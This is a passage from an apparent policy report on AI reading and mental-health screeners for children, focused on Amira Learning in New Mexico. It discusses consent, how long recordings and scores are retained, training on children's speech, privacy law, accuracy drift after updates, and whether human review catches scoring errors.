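Many New Mexico parents objected specifically to audio. The setting probably explains much of the difference between them and the Dutch parents, who were considering an imaginary tool offered by a health service they already knew. Nobody had recorded the Dutch parents' children for a year before telling them. The Dutch sample also leaned towards educated parents, with ten having a high level of education and only one a low level. The interviewers did not correct misunderstandings about AI, so a parent could have welcomed something different from the tool described.

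Courtois and colleagues surveyed 73 parents of children under five in England and found a mixture of worry and optimism about AI-based assessment. A substantial number of parents were ambivalent or unsure. The choice of default is important because it applies to those parents if they do nothing.

The American study *Multi-stakeholder Perspectives on Mental Health Screening Tools for Children* (Kalanadhabhatta, Mateo Santana and colleagues, 2024) examined apps that screen preschool children for behavioural problems at home, using interviews with 26 parents and written comments from 25 clinicians. Both groups saw advantages, including easier access to screening and less pressure on parents, but also raised concerns about trust, possible harm and how such an app would fit with existing services.

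These studies cannot show how many parents would sign a form. Their participants were small groups of people willing to talk to researchers, and such people are likely to return forms more reliably than the average family. The studies are more useful for learning what terms parents want. One is a clear account of the data, which a school can easily provide.

### The child's agreement

The participants in all three studies were adults, although children take the test. American law gives students little formal say before they are 18. Under the PPRA, parents hold the right to consent until the student turns 18 or is legally emancipated. As an exception, a school that collects personal information to sell or use for marketing must offer students "of an appropriate age" their own opportunity to opt out, but it doesn't have to do so for a survey about their mental health.

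Medical research has a stronger tradition of asking the child. Federal rules generally require researchers to seek a child's assent when the child is capable of giving it. The rules set no age, though many review boards start at about seven. They don't apply to routine school screening, which is not research, but they are a sensible model for it.

What a school can meaningfully ask a child depends on the child's age. A toddler can only turn away from the tablet or cry, and an adult should treat that as a reason to stop for the day. A six-year-old can understand that a computer will listen to them read and that the teacher will see how they did, but not what a company might do with the recording later. By about ten, many children can understand that other people may see their score and that it may be kept when they move to the next class. A teenager can often weigh the same considerations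 as a parent, but may care about different ones.

A young child's yes is still weak evidence of agreement. The pressures described in the Education Department's letter, such as the wish to please a teacher, affect a first-grader told to put on a headset at least as much as a teenager given a survey. A refusal is stronger evidence of what the child wants, because the child has refused despite those pressures. But children who find reading hard have the most reason to refuse to read aloud, so a school that excused every child who refused would miss some of those it most wants to find. The school can respect the refusal and keep trying to find out whether the child needs help by offering the test on another day, or with a teacher.

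Some tools are hard to explain honestly to a child beforehand. Kalanadhabhatta and colleagues used an app called EarlyScreen as their example for clinicians. The child helps a baker choose cakes for customers, whose reactions the designers have fixed in advance. Repeated disapproval is meant to frustrate the child while the app records their face and movements. Telling a four-year-old that the customers will complain whatever the child chooses would probably spoil the measurement, so only the parent can meaningfully agree beforehand. The child should at least have an easy way to stop and an explanation afterwards.

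A parent's right to know can conflict with an adolescent's wish for privacy. A 15-year-old may be willing to answer questions about depression or trouble at home only if the answers stay with a counsellor. The consent rule lets a parent block the screening, even if that parent is part of the trouble, and FERPA generally lets the parent see the resulting record. Many states allow teenagers to consent to some counselling on their own, so a student may be able to seek help privately but not take the school's screening that way.

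Passive analysis makes this conflict worse because a school may record a concern that the student has told no one about. A student who fills in a questionnaire can at least decide what to reveal. Lumpkin reports that a Maryland district had classed a child's gender identity as "confidential medical information" that staff could not share with parents, and changed its rules after federal officials accused it of breaking the law. A school that promises teenagers to keep an inferred concern confidential may therefore be unable to keep that promise.

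If a parent signs a consent form when a child is five, the child may still have a flag on file at fifteen. Infinite Campus can also create scores for years before the school switched the system on. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have a right to an "open future", meaning that adults should not close off choices the child could make later. On a similar principle, doctors generally avoid testing children for genetic conditions that appear only in adulthood and that nobody can treat in childhood.

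Reading difficulties are different because help does the most good early, so waiting until 18 for the child's consent would defeat the purpose. The open-future argument is therefore a weak objection to assessing a young child, but a much stronger one to keeping the label after the help has ended. At 18 the student takes over the parent's rights under FERPA, including the right to ask the school to correct inaccurate or misleading records. But an accurate flag would normally stay, even if the student never agreed to it.

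## How long recordings and scores are kept

A flag can stay on a child's record for ten years or more after the recording behind it is deleted. Amira Learning now deletes Albuquerque's test recordings within 48 hours, but the scores stay in the district's records, and deletion doesn't change any speech model already trained on earlier recordings.

### What deleting a recording leaves behind

| Type of data | Example | What usually ends it | After someone deletes the recording |
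|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | Audio of a child reading a passage | The retention setting, or a request from the district | Gone |
| Features | Reading speed, length of pauses | Often nothing, once the company has removed the names | Still there |
| Scores and flags | An "at risk" label for dyslexia | State law on school or medical records | Still there |
| Models | Software trained on many children's speech | A newer version, or a regulator's order | Unchanged |

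Deleting the audio does not delete the features and scores that the software has already calculated from it. Removing a child's data from a trained model is harder, because training adjusts millions of numbers by tiny amounts and no single number holds one child's contribution. Retraining the model without that child's data is sure to work, but it is expensive. Cheaper methods, known as machine unlearning, are hard to check. A speech recognizer is unlikely to replay a child's voice because it produces text. The stronger objection to keeping the model is that the company continues to benefit from a recording the parents never agreed to.

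Amira Learning acts only on a school district's instructions, so its *How to request deletion of your child's data* advises parents to write to the district's records officer. Parents can ask for a list of the data the company holds, for deletion, or for an end to further collection. But state law may require the district to keep test results that have become part of the child's permanent file, and a request generally does not cover de-identified data. Rights also differ by state. In Texas the company has 60 days to delete data after the district asks, while New York and Connecticut give parents a right to review and correct records but no separate right to deletion.

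### The settings for Amira

Under Amira Learning's *Privacy Policy* (2026) of 20 July, recordings stayed available for as long as the child used Amira under the school's contract. The company replaced that policy on 4 August. That day, according to Jones, New Mexico's education department sent districts a memo allowing them to use paper tests or apply for a waiver.

Amira Learning's *Privacy & Security* lists the five settings districts now choose from. The last column below estimates how many days a year a child's test audio would exist, assuming tests on 15 September, 15 January and 15 May and a school year that ends on 31 May.

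| When the company deletes test audio | Who uses or used the setting | Days a year |
|---|---|---|
| When the child stops using Amira or the contract ends | The company's policy until August 2026 | All, after the first test |
| End of the school year | Optional | About 260 |
| Monthly | San Francisco, after the first weekend of the month | 50 to 65 |
| At the weekend | Optional | Up to 18 |
| Within 48 hours | Albuquerque, and any district that makes no choice | 6 |
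| As soon as the software has scored it | Optional | 3 at most |

Under the 48-hour setting, a thief who copied everything on one random day would have about a 2 percent chance of finding a particular child's audio, compared with about 70 percent if the company kept recordings until the end of the school year. The risk is higher in a testing period, when many children's recordings exist at once.

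Even the strictest setting involves a recording. Amira Learning explains in *Amira's Privacy Commitement* that it cannot score speech without creating audio, which it can then delete, usually within minutes and always by midnight. Only a paper test or a version without speaking avoids audio, and the company offers the non-speaking version only to children who have accommodations. In practice sessions, the tutoring program can respond to a child without storing anything, and the company now never saves that audio.

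Mark Angel, the company's chief executive, says recordings help teachers, and KUNM reported his objection that deleting them after 48 hours gives teachers less time to listen. His objection is fair, because a recording made on a Friday afternoon is gone before the teacher returns on Monday. A teacher who wants to compare September and May recordings with a parent also needs the September one kept until May. But this is a reason to keep recordings only for children whose parents would like to hear them.

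Districts mostly have to trust that deletion happened. Albuquerque received a certificate from the company, and Willis reported that Las Cruces received written confirmation. The company's documents are also inconsistent about backups. The company states on its security page that it never backs up audio and that deletion is therefore immediate. Amira Learning's *New Mexico Amira ISIP Assess User Manual* for 2026–27 describes encrypted backups that the company purges "on routine cycles". The manual's model contract lets a district audit the company's privacy measures once a year, which would be one way to check whether data has been deleted.

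### Whether a voice can be de-identified

Amira Learning promises to store audio only in de-identified form, without names or other details that would reasonably identify a child. Each file carries a numeric ID that the company calls "almost impossible to match back to a specific student". In Idaho, the other state that requires Amira, the Department of Education's *Amira Data Privacy* also states that voice data is de-identified.

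But the New Mexico manual also lets teachers replay a particular child's recordings, for example at a parent-teacher conference, so the system must keep some link between the ID and the child. Removing the name protects the child only if a thief who gets the audio doesn't also get the link.

The voice itself can also identify the speaker. A relative or teacher may recognise it, and speaker-recognition software can compare a short clip with other recordings of the same person. Someone in the classroom may also say the child's name. Children's voices change as they grow, which gradually makes an old recording harder to match, but this gives little protection in the first year or two. De-identification is more believable for a reading speed of 40 words a minute, which thousands of children share, than for detailed measurements of pitch and tone, which may fit only one child.

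Amira Learning's *Trust Center* concedes that recordings may count as personally identifiable under FERPA. The model contract requires the company to delete student data, including voice recordings, on request, but exempts de-identified data. The company describes all its stored audio as de-identified, so under a literal reading a district could not order the company to delete any recordings. The company evidently does not read the contract that way, because it promises to erase audio whenever a district asks. A district could still remove the doubt by adding a clause that a child's recorded voice always counts as student data.

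### The argument over "biometric"

Linda Serrato and some parents call the recordings biometric data. New Mexico's education department and the company reply that the recordings are not voiceprints. The company adds that some state laws, including one in Texas, expressly exclude audio recordings from their definition of biometric data.

The company has the stronger argument about the word "biometric" under federal rules. COPPA now covers biometric identifiers that software can use to recognise a person, such as voiceprints. The FTC had proposed adding any data derived from a voice, but dropped this from the final rule. FERPA defines a biometric record similarly.

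Even if the company wins that argument, COPPA's limits on keeping a child's recorded voice still apply. The parents' worry also remains, because anyone who holds a recording, including a thief or a future owner of the company, can make a voiceprint from it later. The company's promise not to make voiceprints doesn't bind anyone else, so deleting the recordings protects the child better.

### Training on children's speech

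Amira Learning's documents give three different accounts of how it uses children's data to improve its models.

- In the July policy, the company wrote that it used recordings to improve its AI models.
- In the August policy, Amira Learning wrote that it trains only on de-identified data and not directly on recordings. A district that chose no audio or a short retention period would prevent the company from training on its data.
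- On its security page, Amira Learning treats training as a separate setting, so a district that turns off audio retention has not declined training.

A district that chose 48-hour deletion because of the August policy could believe it had refused training when it had not. A company can extract features from a recording within minutes and train on those features after the audio is deleted, which can explain how both statements about recordings might be true. San Francisco's school district, SFUSD, describes such an arrangement, in which recordings are deleted monthly but anonymised features continue to be used.

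The model contract goes further than any of these statements. A district that signs it consents to the use of student data for "improving and training" the company's speech recognition and reading models. The company must de-identify the data before sharing it beyond its contractors, but the clause does not require this for training inside the company. The company may keep using de-identified data after the contract ends, and even after the district asks for deletion. The contract overrides the privacy policy where the two conflict. New Mexico's own contract may differ, but any district that signs the template and objects to training should strike out that clause as well as change the setting.

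Banning training would make it harder to reduce recognition errors, which fall greatly when a system is tuned on children's speech. The children who would benefit most are often the ones whose parents have most reason to fear a recording. Instead of using everyone's compulsory test, a company can recruit families who agree to provide recordings and pay them. That costs more and takes longer, but it gives parents a real choice.

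Echelman (2026), in *Tech companies are selling kids' data*, reported that California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Assembly Bill 1159 on 10 September. From 2027, the law will prohibit technology companies from using student data to train or develop AI models. San Francisco's arrangement will then be lawful only if the law does not treat anonymised features as student data. Illinois lawmakers considered a less strict bill in 2026. According to MultiState, which tracks state legislation, it would restrict how companies keep student data and use it for training without explicit consent.

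The rule that New Mexico's education department proposed in the autumn is weaker. It would allow some AI training and exempt existing contracts, and Willis reported that it would also leave some uses of data to be settled by contract. That would do little for parents if districts sign a template that already consents to training. KUNM's *FRI* (2026), a news round-up, reported that lawmakers and district officials at a legislative hearing on 18 November objected to the substance and timing of nearly 30 proposed changes to education rules, including the privacy rule.

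### Federal limits on keeping children's data

The amended COPPA rule also limits retention, and companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply. A company may keep a child's personal information only as long as is reasonably necessary for the specific purpose of collecting it, and never indefinitely. Its online privacy notice must include a written retention policy that states why the company collects the information, the business need for keeping it and the timeframe for deleting it.

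In July 2026, three months after the deadline, Amira Learning's policy set deletion for "weeks or a few months" after the end of the school's contract. The 48-hour default is clearly a timeframe in the rule's sense, but it is doubtful whether this contract-based period is, because a contract that a state renews every year has no fixed end.

When it issued the rule, the FTC explained that companies must get separate parental consent to disclose children's data to third parties, including for training AI. This explanation does not settle whether a company may train its own models on data it collected for a school.

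A company that breaks these rules may have to destroy its models. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, settled an FTC case over Kurbo, a weight-loss app it had marketed to children as young as eight. It paid $1.5 million and had to delete data it had collected without parents' consent and destroy any algorithms built from that data. The FTC's 2023 settlement with Edmodo, the classroom platform, included a similar order. The FTC alleged that Edmodo had kept information from about 36 million student accounts when only about one million were active.

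The case closest to Amira's involves Amazon, which agreed in 2023 to pay $25 million after the FTC alleged that it had kept children's Alexa voice recordings indefinitely by default and had not fully honoured parents' deletion requests. The FTC noted that the recordings were valuable for training Alexa because children speak differently from adults. The settlement bars Amazon from improving its products with recordings that parents have asked it to delete, but does not require it to destroy Alexa's existing speech models.

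All these orders rested on allegations that a company had collected or kept data unlawfully. Such a case would be harder to bring if a district's contract allowed training, at least where the district had the power to consent to it.

### What a breach exposes

In December 2024, a Massachusetts college student used stolen login details to copy data from PowerSchool, whose software stores student records for schools across North America. Federal prosecutors said the stolen data covered more than 60 million students and 10 million teachers. Toronto's school board found that the thief had accessed student records going back to 1985. People who left school in the 1980s had almost nothing to gain from having their records kept in a live system.

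PowerSchool paid a ransom and received a video that appeared to show the thief deleting the data. In May 2025, extortionists used the same data to threaten individual school districts.

Companies can put students' data at risk by leaving old accounts open, as well as by keeping old records. In December 2025 the FTC announced a settlement with Illuminate Education, whose software schools use to track students' progress. A hacker had reached the data of about 10 million students by using the login of an employee who had left three and a half years earlier. The settlement requires Illuminate to delete data it doesn't need and to follow a published retention schedule.

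Amira Learning says it has never had a breach. Deleting audio quickly would limit the damage if one occurred, but a thief could still take scores and flags. These may embarrass a teenager more than a recording of them reading aloud at age six.

### Contesting a score after the recording has gone

If a parent thinks the software transcribed a child's words wrongly because of the child's accent, a teacher could settle the matter in five minutes by listening to the recording. If the recording has been deleted, the parent has only the score to go on.

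In San Francisco, recordings from the autumn tests are deleted after the first weekend in November, but parents may not get the results based on them until 14 December, five weeks later.

FERPA offers a partial remedy, because a school may not destroy a student's records while a parent's request to inspect them is outstanding. But under a 48-hour rule, the parent would have to ask before seeing any result. Starting the retention period when the parents receive the score would help more. The software scores a test within minutes, so a district could send results within a few days and delete the audio two weeks later, unless a parent or teacher disputes the score. This would keep audio longer than Albuquerque does, but for less time than many San Francisco recordings last now.

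A second test with a teacher is often a better answer for the parent because it shows whether the child needs help. That usually matters more than whether the software recognized the child's words correctly in October. The district can also keep a list of the words the software marked wrong, without keeping the recording. If nearly all of them end in a consonant that the child's dialect drops, a teacher has good reason to doubt the score.

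Audits don't require keeping every child's audio. To learn whether flags correctly predict reading difficulties, researchers need scores and later results for the same children, linked by a code, but no recordings. They need audio only to learn whether the software recognizes children's speech correctly, and a sample is enough for that.

A rough calculation shows that the sample can be small. Suppose the software wrongly rejects an average of 3 percent of the words children read correctly, and this rate varies between children with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. Recordings from 100 children would measure their group's average to within about 0.8 points. Five language or dialect groups would need 500 children, less than 1 percent of the children in a state that tests 60,000.

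A state could invite families at random, ask for written consent, and give the recordings to a university with a fixed deletion date and a ban on using them to train AI. The main weakness is that families who agree may differ from those who refuse. If immigrant families mostly refuse, the sample would provide the least evidence about some of the children for whom errors are most likely. The state should publish how many families in each group agreed, and have teachers score some children outside the sample live. Checking whether accuracy changes after an update would require a new sample, or permission to keep the old one longer.

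### Expiry dates for flags

A flag describes a child at one moment, but a record like Infinite Campus's can keep it for years. One remedy is to remove each flag on a set date unless a new assessment confirms it.

The rule would remove most false flags. Suppose 10 of 100 children have the need, and a test correctly flags 8 of them and wrongly flags 9 others. If a second test is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the first test's, about 6 of the correct flags and 1 of the false ones would remain. Errors can repeat across tests, but in the autism study by Gangi and colleagues, a second test would still have removed most of the questionnaire's false flags.

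In the same study, about a third of the correct flags would also have lapsed at the second test. An autism flag should therefore expire only after a specialist has evaluated the child. A reading flag can safely lapse at the end of the school year, since another test follows in the autumn, provided the child's extra lessons do not stop automatically. Those lessons may be why the child passed the second test.

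Laws on school records may prevent a district from erasing an old score. The district can still remove the score from teachers' screens and archive it, with access only for the family, approved researchers and staff who can give a reason for looking. A new teacher would then meet the child without seeing a label from three years earlier, and a parent who needed the history to get a dyslexia assessment could still obtain it.

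## How accuracy changes after a system is deployed

A screener's accuracy figures apply to one version of the software, used with one group of children in one setting, but schools keep relying on them after the software, the children or the setting has changed. Lawmakers in New Mexico worried about training the model, which is only one reason accuracy can change after deployment.

### Where drift comes from

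| What changes | Example | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The company retrains its speech recogniser over the summer | Scores move although the children read as before |
| The children | A district enrols many more children who are new to English | More children flagged who do not have dyslexia |
| The equipment or room | A school moves testing from a quiet library to a full classroom | More misheard words and lower scores |
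| The norms or threshold | The company replaces the group it compares children with | The same score gives a different percentile, so different children are flagged |
| The help | Flagged children get tutoring and catch up | Correct flags look like false positives |

Children can also get used to the software. Albuquerque requires at least 30 minutes a week on Amira, according to the Albuquerque Journal's *APS reports gains across the board in early reading*. By spring a first-grader has had months of practice talking to the program, which could raise the score a little even if the child reads no better. Rebecca Betzen, a school board member, said she had heard from students that the evaluations could be full of errors and easy to get around. Her account is second-hand, but if children do learn tricks and pass them on, the test will get less accurate every year.

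Drift caused by successful help is the hardest kind to recognise. Suppose a school flags 100 children, 60 of whom would finish the year as weak readers without extra lessons. Tutoring lifts 20 of those 60 above the cutoff. Only 40 of the 100 flags now look correct, so the measured positive predictive value (PPV) is 40 percent instead of 60, and more effective tutoring would lower it further. If the company trains its next model on these results, the model will learn not to flag children like those 20, and the next such children may get no tutoring. To avoid this, a school has to record who received help. Researchers can then estimate the effect of the help, for example by comparing children just above and just below the flagging threshold, as Perdomo and colleagues did in Wisconsin.

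The model that is most accurate when a school buys it may lose more accuracy over time than others. Levin, Baker and colleagues studied this in 2022 with software that detects students "gaming" a tutoring program, for instance by clicking through hints to reach the answer. They trained several kinds of model on old records and tested them on records from more than a decade later. A simple decision tree kept its accuracy. More modern methods were more accurate when trained and tested on records from the same period, but lost more accuracy when tested on the later records.

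### The exchange in New Mexico

Lawmakers feared that training on children's voices would change how Amira behaves. Mark Angel, Amira Learning's chief executive, replied that the assessment stays the same throughout a school year. He added that more than 30 state agencies had approved the company and that none would rely on its data if the lawmakers were right, KUNM reported.

If the software stays the same from September to May, a rise in a child's score over that period is not due to a more lenient version. Teachers probably compare a child's earlier and later scores more often than they make any other comparison.

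But the reply doesn't address changes made over the summer. The program uses students' voices for training, according to the same story, so the version children use in August may differ from the one they used in May. If a child is flagged in May and cleared in September, the child's reading may have improved, or different software may have produced the second score. Even while the software is frozen, its accuracy can change because the children, the headsets or the noise in the room change.

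It is also not entirely clear what Angel meant by "the assessment". In its technical guide, Amira Learning writes that it continuously monitors its questions, "allowing for recalibration or replacement as needed", but gives no timetable. Recalibration changes the difficulty the software assigns to a question, which can change a child's score even if the speech recogniser stays the same.

The point about state approvals is weak because an agency approves only the version it has seen. In New Mexico, it is unclear what vetting even that version received.

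The lawmakers treated training as a threat to accuracy, although training on children's speech usually improves recognition. They overlooked that better recognition can also change which children the system flags. If a better recogniser stops rejecting correct answers, scores rise, and a threshold chosen for the old scores will miss some children it used to catch. The company therefore needs to check its thresholds after any update that changes scores, including one that improves recognition.

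### How a small shift changes the flags

If scores follow a bell curve and a school flags the lowest 20 percent, the threshold lies 0.84 standard deviations below the average. An update that raises every score by 0.2 standard deviations would reduce the share flagged to about 15 percent, because only children who would previously have scored more than 1.04 standard deviations below the average would still fall below the threshold. An update that lowers every score by the same amount would increase the share to about 26 percent. In a state that tests 17,000 first-graders, roughly New Mexico's number, the number flagged would go from 3,400 to about 2,500 or 4,400, even though the children themselves had not changed.

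The table shows how the errors change among 1,000 children, 100 of whom have the need. It assumes that the test has 80 percent sensitivity before the update and that scores follow a bell curve both among children with the need and among the others.

| | Before the update | Scores rise by 0.2 | Scores fall by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 154 | 257 |
| Correctly flagged | 80 | 73 | 86 |
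| Wrongly flagged | 120 | 81 | 171 |
| Missed | 20 | 27 | 14 |
| PPV | 40% | 47% | 33% |

The upward shift increases the number of missed children by a third, yet it would look like an improvement because fewer children are flagged and more of the flags are right. No teacher could detect the shift from individual pupils, because their scores vary too much between tests. The correlation between first-graders' scores on two Amira tests taken within two weeks suggests that nearly half of the children move by 0.4 standard deviations or more from one test to the other.

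New norms can change a test's accuracy, just as a new model can. Amira Learning based its 30th-percentile threshold on norms released in August 2023, but the percentiles in the 2025–26 guide come from children tested in 2024–25. If those children read slightly worse than the earlier group, the 30th percentile is now a lower score, and the test flags fewer children than the study would suggest.

### Albuquerque's record scores

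Albuquerque's reading scores in May 2026 were the highest "since at least 2021," according to KUNM's *TUE* (2026), but they come from a different test than the earlier scores.

Several years of results are available for the students the district counts as underserved, who make up roughly 85 percent of the children in these grades. The group includes Native American children, English learners, children with disabilities and children from poor families, all covered by a court ruling, and the district adds Black students. The figures come from NM Education, the Albuquerque Journal's *Underserved APS students hit district early literacy goals* and its later story on gains in early reading.

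| School year | Test | First-graders proficient | Second-graders proficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | Istation | – | 18% |
| 2023–24 | Istation | 24% | 26% |
| 2024–25 | Istation | 23% | 26% |
| 2025–26 | Amira | 24% | 33% |

The second-graders gained about seven points in the year the test changed, but they had gained eight points two years earlier on the old test, so the change of test need not explain the gain. First-graders' scores barely changed. The third-graders' results are better evidence because they take a separate state test that did not change when Amira arrived. The share of them reading at grade level rose from about 32 percent to almost 40 percent in the same year, so some of the second-graders' gain is probably real.

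The first-grade record is less reliable. The Albuquerque Journal reported overall first-grade proficiency of 29 percent in its story on the gains, but KUNM reported 34 percent. That gap is bigger than any change in the first-grade column, and someone would need to explain it before arguing about which test is stricter.

The change of test also affects the district's formal targets. One goal was for 24.3 percent of underserved second-graders to be proficient by May 2026 "as predicted by Istation", but by then the children were taking Amira's test. KUNM reported in July that the district had met its goals for both grades, which is true only if "proficient" means the same thing on both tests.

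### Equating and linking

Test makers deal with this problem by converting scores. The strict form of conversion, called equating, is for versions of the same test that differ only in difficulty. A child who reads 45 words a minute in a hard passage may be as fluent as one who reads 50 in an easy passage, so Amira Learning converts scores from its autumn and spring passages to the winter scale. Conversion between tests with different tasks is usually called linking, and it supports weaker conclusions.

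The company ran a national field test in January and February 2025 to link Amira's new scores to Istation's old ones. About 55,700 children from kindergarten to fifth grade had scores on both tests. The company matched the two sets of scores by percentile, so that, for example, the new score at the 30th percentile corresponds to the old score at the 30th percentile, and then smoothed the resulting curve. A further sample in April, of about 500 children per grade, gave almost the same conversion.

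On average, the link between the two tests is accurate in the grades that matter for Albuquerque. The guide reports that, after conversion, the average difference between the tests is 0.03 in second grade and almost nothing in first, on a scale where scores within a grade have a standard deviation of about 1. An error of 0.03 would change the share of proficient second-graders by only about one percentage point, so it could not produce a gain of seven points. In kindergarten the difference is 0.10, enough to change the share by about four points. These are national averages, and the differences may not be the same in New Mexico, where many children speak Spanish or a Native language at home, because the new test relies on children's speech.

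The two tests agree much less closely on individual children. Their scores had a correlation of 0.60 in kindergarten, 0.73 in first grade and 0.78 in second. If each test flagged the lowest 20 percent, about half of the kindergartners and about four in ten of the first graders flagged by one would not be flagged by the other. Some of this disagreement is ordinary noise, since even the same test taken twice does not give identical results. Still, a district that changes tests can report a steady flag rate even though many of the flagged children are different.

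The New Mexico Public Education Department's *Istation Fact Sheet* (2024) defines five proficiency levels as percentile bands, from the bottom 20 percent to everything above the 80th percentile. A child's level therefore depends on the norm group as well as on how well the child reads.

Scores can rise sharply without any announced change of test. In *Longitudinal Student Assessment Results*, Vásquez (2025) told lawmakers that the share of proficient kindergartners in New Mexico rose from 37 to 50 percent in the last year of Istation, though another slide gives the latter figure as 57 percent. First grade rose by three points and second grade by two. Vásquez, who manages assessment at the department, called the gains unprecedented and pointed to the state's training of teachers in structured reading lessons. That may be right, but because kindergarten rose much more than the next two grades,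 a change in norms or an error in the data is worth ruling out.

A simple way to check the kindergarten gain is to follow the same children for another year. In each of the three previous cohorts, the proficient share fell by two to four percentage points between the end of kindergarten and the end of first grade. A cohort that was 50 percent proficient in 2025 should therefore have been about 46 to 48 percent proficient in 2026. In Albuquerque, at most 34 percent of first-graders were proficient. This proves little by itself, because the district may never have shared in the statewide gain, but the department could do the same calculation for the whole state. A large statewide shortfall would mean that the gain had faded or that the two tests set different standards.

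### Ways to detect drift

The easiest precaution is to keep the software unchanged between releases and attach a version number to every score. When a new version is ready, the company runs it alongside the old one for a while and compares the results before switching. Without version numbers, a researcher who sees the number of flags fall in 2027 cannot tell which children the new software assessed.

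The company can measure the effect of an update by scoring a fixed set of recordings with both the old and new versions. Since the children's voices are identical, any difference in scores must come from the software. If the two versions' scores have a correlation of 0.95, 100 recordings are enough to measure an average shift to within about 0.06 standard deviations, so a shift of 0.2 would be obvious. A state would want about 100 recordings for each main language or dialect group, because an update can help one group and harm another. The company should not keep the recordings, because it could train on them and then pass the test.

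Amira chooses each question based on the child's earlier answers, so a new version might have asked something different, and old recordings cannot show how the child would have responded. The recordings also do not cover children who arrived later or a new brand of headset. To check accuracy in these cases, teachers would have to score a new sample of children live each year, alongside the software.

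Neither method counts missed children. To count them, a state has to repeat full assessments of a random sample of unflagged children every year, and detecting a change takes a large sample. If 2 percent of unflagged first-graders had dyslexia one year and 4 percent the next, a state would need to assess about 1,100 unflagged children each year to have a good chance of detecting the doubling. In New Mexico that is about one in twelve, which would be expensive but possible for the state, though rarely for a single district.

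Schools can also track the share of children flagged, broken down by school, language and type of device. This costs almost nothing because the software already produces the data. In New Mexico, for example, the share of first-graders flagged fell from 45 to 16.7 percent. A sudden change like this does not show what went wrong, or whether anything did, but it is a reason for the state to pay for one of the other checks.

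The maker of Canvas Dx, the autism device, checked its results against the judgement of a panel of specialists. Accuracy can drift even though the algorithm is locked, for instance if clinics begin prescribing the device for children with subtler signs, and repeating the check every year would reveal this. But the specialists worked from the same videos as the device, so if parents' videos became less informative, both could make the same errors and the check would not detect them.

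### Rules for changing a medical device

In the United States, the maker of a medical device generally needs a new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. That rule suits AI poorly, because a developer may want to retrain a model several times a year. In 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve a plan for future changes, called a predetermined change control plan. The maker can then make any change the plan covers without applying again.

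The FDA's guidance for AI devices, which it completed in December 2024, asks for three things in such a plan:

- A description of the specific changes the maker intends to make.
- A protocol for developing and testing each change, including the data it will use, the results the new version must achieve and how users will learn of the update.
- An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and in combination.

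A plan for an autism app might let the maker retrain the model on data from more toddlers, as long as sensitivity and specificity, measured on a separate set of children, did not fall for either sex or any racial group. The maker would not release a version that failed this test. The plan could not extend an app for toddlers to ten-year-olds, because changes have to stay within the device's intended use.

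The main strength of this arrangement is that the maker commits to a standard before seeing the results. A company that tests first and sets the standard afterwards can nearly always find a measure on which the new version did well. But the plan covers only changes the maker chooses to make. If the children or clinics change, the plan will not reveal it unless the maker also monitors the device in use.

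### What schools have instead

The FDA does not review reading tests, and American schools have no real equivalent to its review. New Mexico law, for example, does not define the state's approach to AI in public education, according to the Legislative Education Study Committee's *Artificial Intelligence in K-12 Education* (2026). The National Center on Intensive Intervention, which rates screeners, comes closest. Amira Learning writes that it regularly updates its research as the test and the centre's standards change. This is good practice, but a company that didn't do it would lose at most its rating. An update can reach every classroom that uses the test before anyone outside the company has tested it.

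The EU's AI Act is closer to the device rules. It requires providers of high-risk systems, which include those that evaluate learning outcomes, to monitor performance after sale and to repeat their assessment after a substantial modification. As with the FDA's plans, changes the provider specified at the outset do not count as substantial. For education, however, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so no regulator has to approve the new version.

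An American state can get much of this protection through its contracts. New Mexico's education department is taking proposals for future reading tests and, as Romero reported, will judge them partly on technical quality. The department could require a version number on every score, notice of each update, the results of re-scoring a fixed set of recordings, and a new study of the threshold whenever average scores change by more than an agreed amount.

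The contract would also have to cover faults that appear mid-year. Suppose the company discovers in October that its recogniser rejects correct answers from children with a particular accent. Angel's rule of no changes before summer would keep the scores comparable but leave the error in place for eight months. The company could instead fix the fault at once and report winter scores from both versions, so that teachers can act on the corrected score and researchers can still compare winter with autumn. Children wrongly flagged in the autumn would need a new test, because Albuquerque's 48-hour rule would leave no recordings to rescore.

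## Whether human review catches mistakes

A person can make the final decision about a child without checking whether the system's flag is right. A teacher who sees "at risk" beside a name and moves the child to a reading group has approved the score without checking it. To review the flag, the teacher needs time to hear the child read or look at recent schoolwork, and the authority to remove the flag or add one. The teacher also needs to find out later how the child did, in order to learn which flags were wrong and get better at spotting them.

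Reviewers who see only the flagged children can't find those the screener missed, however skilled they are. Suppose a screener flags 80 children correctly and 90 wrongly, and misses 20. Good reviewers might dismiss 60 percent of the wrong flags and only 10 percent of the correct ones. That would leave 72 correct flags and 36 wrong ones, raising the positive predictive value from 47 to 67 percent, but the number of children who go without help would rise from 20 to 28.

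### A hotline score that was sometimes wrong

Some of the best evidence on human review comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Since August 2016, staff on the county's child-abuse hotline have seen a risk score from 1 to 20 when they decide which reported families to investigate. The score draws on county records, such as earlier welfare cases and criminal history. For the highest-risk cases, the screen labels an investigation "mandatory", though staff can decline one if a supervisor approves.

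The fault fed wrong data into some of the calculations. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) worked out what each score should have been and compared it with what staff did. Staff investigated 66 percent of cases labelled mandatory, but 57 percent of those that had the label only because of the fault, so they resisted some of the errors, though not many. They might have investigated many of those cases anyway, since they investigated about 45 percent of cases overall.

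Staff did much better when the score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 percent of the rest. The investigators who visited these families then opened a case for more than half of those whose scores had been too low, compared with 15 percent of the others.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think two conditions helped staff catch mistakes. Staff heard the call and could look up the county's records, which often held the correct data, and they had made these decisions for years without a score. But they corrected individual cases without finding the underlying fault. The researchers suggest that showing the data behind each score might have helped staff notice the fault, or might have led them to trust the display and stop checking the records.

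Experience seems to affect how much reviewers rely on an algorithm. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that less experienced call screeners followed an algorithm's score more closely than senior colleagues who had decided cases before the score existed. Schools could face the same problem in a few years, when many first-grade teachers will never have scored a reading test by hand.

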